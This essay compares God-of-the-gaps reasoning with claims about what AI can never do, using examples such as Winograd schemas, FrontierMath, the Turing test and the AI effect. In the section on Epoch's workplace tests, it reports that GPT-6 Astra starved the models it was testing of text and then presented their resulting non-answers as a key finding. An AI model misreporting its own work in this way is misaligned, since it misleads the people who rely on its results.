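# The god-of-the-gaps objection and claims about what AI cannot do

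## What is wrong with finding God in the gaps of science

The "God of the gaps" is God used to explain whatever science has not yet explained. The phrase is nearly always a criticism. Suppose a believer argues that God must have started life on earth because no chemist can say how it started. A critic will reply that the believer is using God to fill a gap in present knowledge, and that chemists may yet find the explanation. Paul Herrick, who defends arguments for God's existence, summarizes the reasoning in a post for the University of Notre Dame Press: science has not explained some phenomenon, therefore God caused it, therefore God exists. He agrees with the critics that this is a fallacy.

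A gap argument rests its conclusion on something not yet known or not yet done, whether or not it involves God. Some gap arguments are good, so it matters what the critics are objecting to. They may mean that the believer has a poor idea of God, reasons badly, or expects a gap to remain despite science's record of filling them. A person can accept any one of these objections and reject the other two.

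### The believers who objected first

In *The Ascent of Man* (1894), based on his Lowell Lectures of the previous year, the Scottish evangelist Henry Drummond mocked the "reverent minds" who search nature and the books of science for "gaps which they will fill up with God" (ch. 10, "Involution"). If God lives only there, he asked, "where shall we be when these gaps are filled up?" Drummond accepted evolution as God's way of creating, and he thought a God present in the whole process was far grander than an "occasional wonder-worker".

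The phrase "God of the gaps" does not appear in Drummond's chapter, although Holder (2009), in *Science and Religion in the Theology of Dietrich Bonhoeffer*, traces it to him. William Hallock Johnson (1926) came closer in *Can the Christian Now Believe in Evolution?*, which has a chapter titled "God in the Gaps" that opens with Drummond's questions. The exact phrase appears in *Scientific Theory and Religion* (1933), the printed version of lectures that Ernest Barnes, the Bishop of Birmingham, gave at Aberdeen from 1927 to 1929. Barnes complained that people who looked for God at the first appearance of life, mind or humans had made him "God of the gaps in human knowledge".

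The German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer came to the idea through physics, while reading Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's *The World View of Physics* in a Nazi prison in 1944. On 29 May he wrote to a friend that if God serves as a stop-gap for incomplete knowledge, each advance of knowledge pushes God back, and God is "continually in retreat". He wanted people to find God in what they know, and he applied the point to death, suffering and guilt as well as to science. Like Drummond, he wrote as a believer and didn't use the phrase "god of the gaps". In his last letter from that prison, dated 23 August, he wrote, "I am so sure of God's guiding hand" (quoted in *Man Come Of Age*, Bube, 1971).

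Charles Coulson, an Oxford mathematician and a Methodist, popularized the phrase "god of the gaps" in *Science and Christian Belief* (1955). He wrote that gaps in scientific knowledge tend to shrink. Three years later he told an audience that Christians who meet something unknown to science should "become better scientists".

### A God who is absent from everything explained

Drummond's complaint was mainly theological. He thought that reserving a few points in natural history for divine action removes God from all the rest: "If God appears periodically, He disappears periodically." Simmons, in the encyclopedia entry *God of the Gaps*, makes the same complaint using an old distinction between primary and secondary causes. Secondary causes are the materials and mechanisms that scientists study, while primary causes concern the ends and purposes of things. Simmons considers it a category mistake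 to fill a gap in a mechanism with God, because this makes God one more part of the mechanism.

The usual reply is that a believer need not choose between finding God in the laws of nature and finding God in the gaps. Kojonen (2016), in *The God of the Gaps, Natural Theology, and Intelligent Design*, points out that Christians have historically held both that God acts through the ordinary course of nature and that God works miracles. Someone can believe that God sustains every chemical reaction and also made the first cell directly. Johnson took this view in 1926. He granted that looking for God only in gaps puts theism in a dangerous position, but he feared that a God who acts only through general laws never acts freely or personally, and he wanted to find God both in the laws and in the "big lifts" of nature.

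This dispute is about what sort of God to believe in, so it is irrelevant to an atheist and has no bearing on how life began. Bonhoeffer, with his image of the retreating God, adds a practical warning that a faith built on gaps will weaken as they close, but the warning is worth heeding only if those gaps are likely to close.

### The charge of arguing from ignorance

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. Kojonen had trouble finding anyone who argues for God in this way, and his best example comes from Jack Chick's comic *Big Daddy*. In it, a creationist student asks his professor what holds the atomic nucleus together, given that protons repel one another, and answers that Christ does. Physicists now explain this by the strong nuclear force. But the student's argument would have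 been bad even if they had never heard of that force, because he gave no reason to think that an undiscovered force could not be responsible.

Larmer (2002), in *Is there anything wrong with "god of the gaps" reasoning?*, denied that real gap arguments are usually like this. He concluded that "there is nothing wrong with the reasoning typically involved" (quoted in the blog post *Larmer on God of the Gaps reasoning*, 2007). On his account, people who point to a gap generally claim to know something about what natural causes can and cannot do. A search that finds nothing can also be evidence of absence. Someone who looks in the bathroom and sees no Great Dane has good evidence that there isn't one there. Kojonen, who reuses the example, adds that failing to see bacteria there with the naked eye is no evidence that the room is free of them.

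*In What Sense are God of the Gaps Arguments Fallacious or Legitimate?* (Preston, 2024) distinguishes two forms of the argument. One concludes that God is active in some part of nature because nobody has proved otherwise. Preston classes this as an assertion about the burden of proof. Johnson's chapter ends with a similar claim, that "no ascertained facts" prevent Christians from attributing the origin of life to God. This may let believers keep their belief, but it gives others no reason to adopt it.

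In the other form, nobody has established a natural cause for an event, therefore the event has none. Here Preston finds an unstated premise and a valid pattern, which logicians call denying the consequent. In full it runs:

- If there were a natural cause, investigators would have found it by now.
- They have not found it.
- Therefore there is no natural cause.

Preston considers neither form fallacious once its premises are stated, but judges the one about natural causes considerably stronger, provided that strong evidence supports its empirical premises. That is a large condition, because it is far from obvious that investigators would by now have found the natural cause of, say, the first cell if there were one. Even if the premises are true, the argument shows only that there is no natural cause, and inferring God from that requires further reasons.

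### How much a failed search proves

The premise that investigators would have found the cause by now is seldom simply true or false. It is more or less probable, and a short calculation shows how much depends on the degree. Let *d* be the chance that the search would have found a natural cause if one exists. If a cause exists, the search misses it with probability 1 − *d*. If none exists, the search is certain to come back empty. An empty result is therefore 1/(1 − *d*) times as likely without a cause as with one, and by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence:

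new odds against a natural cause = old odds against it × 1/(1 − *d*)

For someone who was 99% confident at the outset that a natural cause exists, the figures come out as follows.

| Chance *d* that the search would have found the cause | Factor 1/(1 − *d*) | Probability of no natural cause after the failed search (1% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2% |
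| 0.99 | 100 | 50% |

For the Great Dane, *d* is close to 1, so one glance is enough to tell whether the dog is there. For bacteria and the naked eye, *d* is practically zero, so the factor is 1 and looking changes nothing. At *d* = 0.2, a failed search counts only slightly against a natural cause. Even when a search had a 90% chance of success, its failure leaves this investigator thinking a natural cause about ten times as likely as not.

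Many failed searches can add up if they are independent. Ten at *d* = 0.2 multiply the odds by about 9.3, nearly as much as a single one at 0.9. But if every laboratory lacks the same instrument or shares the same wrong idea, they will all fail together, and the tenth failure adds almost no evidence to the first. Kojonen reports a thought experiment by the philosopher Del Ratzsch in which scientists have worked on the natural origin of life for ten thousand years and the difficulties have only grown. Ratzsch argues that they could then fairly conclude something about what nature cannot do. The example is persuasive because such a long and varied effort would make *d* high.

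The actual search is much shorter, and its *d* is hard to estimate. Some biologists of Johnson's day held that life arose in ancient seas under conditions that nobody can now reproduce. Johnson reasonably objected that this made the theory impossible to prove or disprove. But it also means that failed laboratory experiments were no evidence against the theory, because on that view they would have failed whether or not the theory was true.

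### The record of closing gaps

The calculation starts with how likely a natural cause was before anyone looked. Coulson's remark about shrinking gaps bears on that starting probability. A commenter under the blog post about Larmer calls it a "pessimistic induction": people have concluded before that nature could not account for something, later work showed that it could, and so the next such conclusion is probably wrong too. This objection is a claim about probabilities that depends on the historical record, not a charge that the believer has made a logical error.

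The standard example is the solar system. In Holder's account, which follows Weizsäcker, Johannes Kepler found simple mathematical laws in the motions of the planets and saw God in the laws. Isaac Newton derived Kepler's laws from deeper ones, could not explain why the system stays so stable, and brought in God to keep it in order. Pierre-Simon Laplace then removed the need for such interference with his nebular hypothesis, on which the sun and planets condensed out of a rotating cloud. Torrance (2023) considers the view that Newton was a God-of-the-gaps thinker part of a "myth". If that is right, Newton is a poor example of the mistake, but the gap in astronomy still closed, which is all the induction requires.

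The claim that gaps always shrink is too strong, although one exception does not cancel a long run of successes. People once took maggots in rotting meat as proof that life arises from dead matter. Louis Pasteur's experiments ruled out that explanation and so opened a gap. Johnson emphasized this gap, and quoted the biologist E. B. Wilson's remark of 1900 that the study of the cell had seemed "to widen rather than to narrow" the distance between the simplest organisms and the inorganic world. Ninety years after Johnson's book, the origin of life was still Kojonen's main example of a possible gap.

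The harder problem is deciding which past cases are relevant. Kojonen argues that the induction is strong where a question closely resembles ones that scientists have already solved, and weak where it does not. He places arguments for God on a continuum. Arguments from particular biological structures are near one end, because they look like ordinary scientific problems. The question of why there is something rather than nothing is near the other, because no experiment seems able to address it. He concedes that people will disagree about where an argument belongs, because they disagree about how closely it resembles solved problems, and that the boundary may shift as research continues. This seems right, and it means that the inductive objection has to be made case by case.

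### Present limits, limits in principle and intelligent design

A present limit is something that existing systems fail to do when people test them, and it implies nothing about later systems. A limit in principle is something that no system of a stated kind could ever do, for a stated reason. No inventor has built a perpetual motion machine, and that alone would be only a present limit. It is also a limit in principle because the conservation of energy rules out any machine that is supposed to give out energy without drawing on a supply. An engineer who knows this can reject a new design without testing it.

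Kojonen reports that the mathematician John Lennox draws a similar line between "gaps of ignorance" and "gaps in principle". Lennox's example of a gap in principle is writing, because the physics and chemistry of paper and ink cannot explain a meaningful text without an author. Kojonen finds this reasonable but notes that some reductionists, who think that physics ultimately explains everything, will reject it. Both sides can at least examine the reason Lennox gives.

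Intelligent design, the movement that infers a designer from features of living things, is the obvious test case. Kojonen searched its literature for a major proponent who argues simply from the lack of a natural explanation and found none. The nearest is Phillip E. Johnson (not the Johnson of 1926), who spends most of *Darwin on Trial* attacking Darwinian theory and then concludes in favor of creation by default. Kojonen reads him as holding that living things plainly appear designed, so evolutionists must show otherwise. That may clear him of arguing from ignorance, but his argument is still close to the burden-of-proof form, which Preston considers much weaker.

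Michael Behe, another leading proponent, tries to explain why evolution could not have produced some systems in the cell. He calls them irreducibly complex, meaning that they need all their parts to work, and argues that evolution therefore could not have assembled them one useful step at a time. The usual example is the bacterial flagellum, the rotating tail with which some bacteria swim. If he were right, evolution would be unable to explain these systems even in principle, rather than merely not having explained them yet. The biologist Jerry Coyne replies that evolution can build such systems from parts that already had other functions, and that biologists are beginning to work out plausible routes. Because his reply challenges Behe's reasoning, it would count against the argument even if nobody had yet traced the full history of any one system.

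Kojonen thinks critics of intelligent design should name the premise they find weak. He allows that scientists could one day find a limit to what natural processes can do, but he does not endorse the claim that they have found one. In his view, the robust form of the God-of-the-gaps objection is that someone has invoked God where it would be more reasonable to wait for a scientific explanation. To show this, a critic has to examine the evidence about the particular gap, and can apply the label only afterwards.

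## From "AI cannot do this yet" to "AI never will"

People were already making gap arguments about computers when only a handful existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the English mathematician Alan Turing replied to a family of objections he called "arguments from various disabilities". The objector grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but says that no machine will ever do X. Turing's examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humor, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new.

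Turing noticed that people seldom supported these claims, and he suspected that they were generalizing from a poor sample. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime. Most are ugly, each serves one narrow purpose, and none is much use for even a slightly different one, so the person concludes that all machines must be like this. English children might conclude in the same way that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. Turing attributed many of these shortcomings to the very small storage capacity of most machines, a limit that need not be permanent.

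### The missing premise

The argument about AI usually has three steps:

- Existing AI systems fail at X.
- No known method achieves X.
- Therefore machines cannot do X.

The claim that AI cannot do X yet can be a true report of a present limit. The claim that current methods cannot do X goes further, because a system with a sound method may still fail for lack of data or computing power. The claim that AI will never do X is the gap argument. It depends on the premise that if machines could do X, somebody would have built one that does it by now.

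The formula for failed searches, 1/(1 − *d*), shows how much evidence that premise provides. Here *d* is now the chance that existing methods would already have achieved X if any machine could. Someone who starts at even odds should end up 53% confident that X is beyond machines if *d* is 0.1, 67% if it is 0.5, and 91% if it is 0.9. So the failure of today's systems can be serious evidence, but only after a long effort with varied methods. For a technique only a few months old, *d* is low, and its failures show little about what machines can do.

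The same failures may still be strong evidence about the model that was tested. If a model gets a problem wrong in a hundred varied attempts, it very probably cannot solve that problem, since a model that could would most likely have succeeded at least once. Those attempts are much weaker evidence about a model trained next year on different data.

### Three claims that came with a test

Most claims about what AI cannot do are too vague to check, but the claim that it cannot solve Winograd schemas is an exception. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In *Winograd and WinoGrande*, Keshwani explains an example in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. "They" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Readers see this at once because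 they know how councilmen and demonstrators behave.

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd schema challenge*, proposed a collection of such sentences as an alternative to Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. They chose sentences whose answers, they believed, a program could not easily find using "statistical techniques over text corpora". Early results supported them. The best entrant in a 2016 contest scored 58%, according to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, and the organizers awarded no prize. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, including two of the three original proposers, reports that several systems had passed 90% by 2019. These systems were language models trained on large amounts of text and then further trained on problems of this kind, so they succeeded using the statistical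 techniques that the challenge was meant to resist.

The next claim was about image generators. In June 2022 they could draw everything in a detailed request but tended to combine the parts wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of this. As he recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a commenter called Vitor objected that the task needed an internal model of the world, and that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI. They bet $100 on five prompts, with a model drawing ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail for three of the five prompts.

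The best models of June 2022 managed none of the five. Three months later Alexander announced that he had won with three, but outside graders allowed him only one. In January 2024 they allowed two. On June 1, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five, and the judge both sides had accepted agreed that Alexander had won. Some optimists had also been wrong. The 85 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance of a win during 2023 at 90%.

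The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but denies that AI has mastered "compositionality", the ability to build wholes correctly out of parts. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he points out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them. He gave GPT-4o a new prompt that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed all four times. He predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in large language models. Alexander also found a complicated prompt that GPT-4o could not get right.

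Marcus is right about the limits of what the bet shows. Its outcome refutes a forecast about five prompts, which are too few to test a general ability. His own forecast has a year left. Willison (2026) reproduces a picture from April in which a newer OpenAI model drew an astronaut riding a pelican on a bicycle, with a horse riding the astronaut. Earlier systems failed at this kind of scene, but this is one picture, and Marcus had made the horse riding an astronaut a well-known test in 2022.

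The third case is FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024 with help from more than 60 mathematicians. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the research-level problems, called them extremely hard and thought Tier 3, then the hardest level, might hold AI up for several years. His forecast appears in a history of the benchmark by the Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

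In July 2025 Epoch added a harder Tier 4. Professors and postdocs turned weeks of their own research into its problems, which have answers a computer can check. The best score was then about 5%, and Epoch suggested on its website that some problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said other models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was close to his own. Astra's score came less than two years after Tao's forecast, which was about easier problems.

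The first and last Tier 4 scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and dropped 7 after an audit in June 2026. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and could see many of the problems and solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch had kept from OpenAI and 25% of the others, so prior access is unlikely to explain that model's score.

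None of these people said "never". Levesque and his colleagues made a claim about one family of methods, Vitor accepted a three-year deadline, and Tao spoke of several years. Their claims could be checked partly because they were modest. In all three cases, informed people underestimated how soon AI would overcome a current limit, which is some reason to distrust bolder claims that rest on the same kind of evidence.

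### A limit that still stands

Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, where they still fall short. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee gets. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

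In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. By the standard it applies to people, Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the models it was testing to so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

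Epoch tested six models again in November, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

This is good evidence of a present limit, and better than most benchmark scores because the tasks are real work. It is weak evidence of a lasting limit, partly because the models were new, so *d* is low. The way tasks are chosen also weakens it. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. That is a sensible way to keep a test useful, but if Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, the models will always fail at the ones that remain.

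### Why a list of failed predictions misleads

Alexander concludes from cases like his that every time people have claimed AI could never do something without real understanding, AI has done it with better pattern-matching. Critics of God-of-the-gaps arguments make the same inductive objection, which is only as strong as the cases that support it.

People remember failed predictions more often because they make good stories, while nobody has a reason to bring up a claim that still holds. Suppose, in an invented example, that people remember 90% of the claims about what AI would never do that AI has since overtaken, and only 30% of the others. If someone can remember 20 such claims and AI has overtaken 18 of them, the 90% failure rate among those 20 is higher than the rate among all the claims.

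| | Claims remembered | Chance of remembering one | Claims actually made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaken | 18 | 90% | 18 / 0.9 = 20 |
| Still standing | 2 | 30% | 2 / 0.3 ≈ 6.7 |
| Share overtaken | 90% | | 75% |

The true share is 75%. If people remembered only 10% of the surviving claims, the two on the list would represent 20, and the true share would be 50%. Nobody knows what proportion of claims people actually remember, so even a long list of embarrassing quotations cannot give a reliable figure.

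Reports of AI successes are also selective. *FrontierMath Erdős* cites Tao's remark in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". To avoid this problem, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list of 68 mathematical problems beforehand. All were open in August 2026 and came from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five AI systems each had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four solved none. Similarly, a fair record of claims about AI would require someone to write down every claim when people make it and return to all of them later.

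There is also a bias in the other direction, because a claim that AI will never do X can be proved wrong at any time but can't be proved right by waiting. In the example, 75% of the claims have failed so far, but the eventual share could be higher because some of the remaining 6.7 may fail next year.

Only some claims about what AI cannot do get tested. Hong and her colleagues note that benchmark designers often aim just beyond what past systems could do, and often choose tasks that are easy to grade. Those are the limits AI is most likely to overcome soon. The three cases above all concern tasks with fairly definite right answers, whereas the work of Epoch's staff requires judgment about what is worth finding out. The record is therefore a better guide to how AI will do on the next mathematics benchmark than to how it will do in the next research job.

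### When the claim comes with a reason

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do more than point to failures. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) they argue that artificial general intelligence, a single system as capable as a human across most tasks, is impossible for mathematical reasons. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument and replies to it. Its main steps are:

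- The human brain is a complex system.
- The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive system in software, which takes a mathematical model that predicts its behavior.
- Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- Therefore artificial general intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith give some argument for the third step. They say that averaging over a complex system loses information about it, and that the system's behavior depends on more than the last step or two of its history. They conclude that no predictive model will fit the data such a system produces, and they compare artificial general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

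William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, thinks Landgrebe and Smith conflate two senses of "cannot": that no mathematics now known can model complex systems well enough, and that no mathematics ever could. They assert the second, but he finds that their wording often supports only the first, as in "any existing form of mathematics" and "any known type of mathematical model". They answer that the necessary advance in mathematics would have to be greater than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and asks whether physicists before Newton and Leibniz would not have said the same about calculus.

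He also rejects the second step. He argues that a machine might get the same results as a person without copying anyone's brain, and that it need only come within the range of human ability. People manage with partial and often mistaken models of the world, so he sees no reason a machine would need a perfect one. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

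His reply succeeds, though he asks for too much when he demands a logical proof. The law of physics that rules out perpetual motion rests on enormous evidence, not on logic alone. Landgrebe and Smith would need a similarly well-supported principle that covers every design. Instead, they have a long record of failed attempts to model complex systems. That record may make *d* fairly high for the modeling problem, but it is weak evidence against a machine that doesn't need such a model.

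One of their more specific claims was that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation as a whole. Rapaport observed in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way, although he denied that it understood what it was saying. His reply shows only that this argument has not ruled out general intelligence, not that general intelligence is achievable.

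### Proved limits and conjectured ones

Rapaport's model of a real impossibility result is the halting problem, which goes back to Turing's work in 1936. The problem is to write a program that can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will stop or run forever on that input. A short proof shows that no such program can exist.

Suppose somebody had written a program, H, that could correctly predict whether any program would stop on a given input. It would then be easy to write another program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If H predicts that the program stops, D runs forever, and if H predicts that it runs forever, D stops. When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H cannot be right about every program.

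This is a limit in principle. Nobody has to estimate *d*, because the proof covers every program that any person or AI will ever write. Programs can still settle the question for a great many other programs, but no program can settle it for all of them. The proof also doesn't show that humans have an advantage. In his 1950 paper, Turing discussed results of this kind and noted that nobody had proved the human intellect free of similar limits.

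The Exponential Time Hypothesis looked a little like such a limit. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which each of *n* variables must be set to "true" or "false" to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. Faster methods existed, but in the worst case their work still grew exponentially, and the hypothesis was that this held for every possible method. Many computer scientists relied on it to argue that other problems were hard too.

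But it was a conjecture, and much of its support came from capable people having looked for a fundamentally faster method without finding one. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Results that had assumed the hypothesis lost that support. The unsolvability of the halting problem can't be overturned in this way, because it rests on a proof rather than on failed searches.

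## Changing the standard after a machine has met it

When a machine does something that people said it could not do, they can admit the mistake or decide that the task never required intelligence. The tendency to do the latter is called the AI effect. In *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that this was not thinking. She also noticed an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorbed AI's successes, leaving AI researchers with only unsolved problems.

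The best-known summary is "Tesler's Theorem", which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reported in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." The computer scientist Larry Tesler later said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Tesler's version is the more serious charge because it concerns what people think intelligence is, rather than the name of a research field. It amounts to accusing them of moving the goalposts, or changing the standard for success after somebody has met it.

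### Why an achievement stops counting

Sometimes only the label changes. Reading printed text and recognizing speech were once central problems in AI, and engineers now treat both as ordinary software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked in 2006 that people stop calling a technology AI once it is useful and common enough. They can do this without denying anything about the technology. Use of the label also depends on the field's reputation. Researchers avoided it during the "AI winters", when confidence and funding fell, and companies now use it freely in marketing.

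In other cases people learn how a program works, and it no longer looks like thought to them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told *Wired* in 2002 that each time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence it "stops being magical", and people say it is just a computation. That reaction is a feeling rather than an argument. If explaining an ability showed that it was not intelligence, explaining the brain would show that humans are not intelligent. The mechanism can still matter, though. A teacher who learns that a student memorized the answers has good reason to think less of the exam result.

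People may also change the standard to protect a special place for humans, as the computer scientist Michael Kearns suggested in 2004. Psychologists have begun to test whether people have this motive.

### Experiments on human specialness

Stanford researchers Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the question when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. People who discussed the news seemed defensive and kept turning to what AI could not yet do. Santoro and Monin's paper *The AI Effect* (2023) reports a survey and four experiments with a total of 5,111 participants.

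*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Lee Simmons, 2023) describes Santoro and Monin's main design. They listed 20 human attributes, expecting people to see ten, such as logic, language and memory, as shared with AI, and the other ten, such as humor, morality and love, as distinctively human. The 200 people they surveyed rated humans as more capable on all 20, but the difference was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones. About 800 others then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. In a later experiment, simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

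Santoro and Monin had also expected participants to downgrade the attributes that humans share with machines, but participants did not think logic any less central to human nature because machines had become good at it. This fits poorly with the usual account, because McCorduck and Tesler both described a downgrade. Participants were also rating what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. The experiments therefore show that news about AI changes how people describe humanity, but not that anyone refused to credit a machine with an achievement.

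The experiments took place before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, give some reason to doubt that they do. They questioned people before and after showing them a language model's responses. Afterwards, participants rated agency (the ability to do things) and experience (the ability to feel) as less uniquely human, but rated their own agency and experience more highly. This does not contradict Santoro and Monin, since something can be essential to humans without being unique to them, as breathing is. But it doesn't fit the simple view that contact with AI makes people defensive.

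*AI-induced dehumanization* reports that people who see a humanlike mind in a machine may come to see other people as less human. This effect seems to depend on the kind of machine. According to PsyPost, it reversed when the researchers described a robot as having superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision.

Studies of art come closer to the motive that Kearns had in mind. In *Defending humankind* (2023), people liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made, and the drop was larger among those who believed that only humans are creative. *Moving the Goal Posts* describes an experiment in which some participants judged an AI-made sculpture before a human-made one. Compared with participants who had seen only human work, they gave more weight to criteria that apply less well to AI when they judged the human-made sculpture.

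Some people probably change their standards to protect human distinctiveness. But a standard adopted for suspect motives can still be a good one, and chess is a useful case for separating people's motives from the merits of their standards.

### What Deep Blue showed about chess

A proxy test is a task people use as a sign of a wider ability that is hard to test directly. Chess long served as a proxy for intelligence. In a 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess, the mathematician Claude Shannon predicted that a machine that played well would force people either to accept mechanized thinking or to narrow their idea of thinking.

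In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat every human at chess would have general intelligence, and that it might decline a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second but could not hold a conversation. Critics said it had won by brute force, without understanding the game.

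Hofstadter saw his change of mind about chess as a discovery, not an excuse. He had made a definite prediction about what a champion program would be like, and Deep Blue refuted it. He had already begun to change his mind in 1996, when the machine won a single game against Kasparov. He told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it did not. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an airplane flies without flapping its wings.

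Bayes' theorem shows how a proxy test can lose its value in this way. A win at chess multiplies the odds that a program has general intelligence by

chance that a program with general intelligence would win ÷ chance that a program without it would win

Suppose that in 1979 someone put the chance that a machine with general intelligence would beat the world chess champion at 50%, and the chance that a machine without it would do so at 1%. A win would then multiply the odds that the machine had general intelligence by 50, which is strong evidence. Deep Blue showed that the 1% figure was far too low. If it is also 50%, the factor is 1 and a win is no evidence at all. Skill at chess can still be a fair sign of wider ability in a person, because nobody can examine 200 million positions a second as Deep Blue did.

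Dismissing Deep Blue's play as brute force would be an evasion for someone who had held that playing chess well is itself a form of intelligence, whatever the method, because Deep Blue met that standard.

### Passing the Turing test

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a human after five minutes of questioning. In Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, questioners held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a humanlike character. They were right only 27% of the time, so the model easily met Turing's standard, about 25 years later than he predicted.

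But the questioners also chose ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s, over the real person 23% of the time, so a five-minute test with ordinary questioners is evidently not very demanding.

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) argues that there are many Turing-like tests rather than a single one to pass. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's contrast between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. In a friendly conversation, the judge is an ordinary person who implicitly compares the machine with other ordinary people, and current models pass. In aggressive probing, the judge is an expert who looks for whatever is missing and compares the machine with an ideally intelligent human, and Rapaport thinks current models fail. He adds that passing matters less than whether people accept a model's answers at face value, which many already do.

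Some people had asked for tougher judges long before 2025. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. A sceptic who holds out for that version is keeping to a standard that predates language models by many years, though asking for it after 2025 may look like changing the standard.

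### When a new standard is fair

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives good reasons for revising standards. A test designed for humans carries unstated assumptions, such as that the test-taker has not memorized much of the internet. GPT-4, released in 2023, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones. A neural network that classified skin lesions accurately turned out to be relying partly on rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. Mitchell also points out that a person who is good at one task is often good at similar tasks, whereas AI can excel at one and fail at the next.

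Mihai Nadin, who works on the theory of computing, proposes a different revision in *Intelligence at any price?* (2023). He would judge intelligence partly by how much energy and data a system needs to achieve its results, so a machine could match a person's performance and still count as less intelligent.

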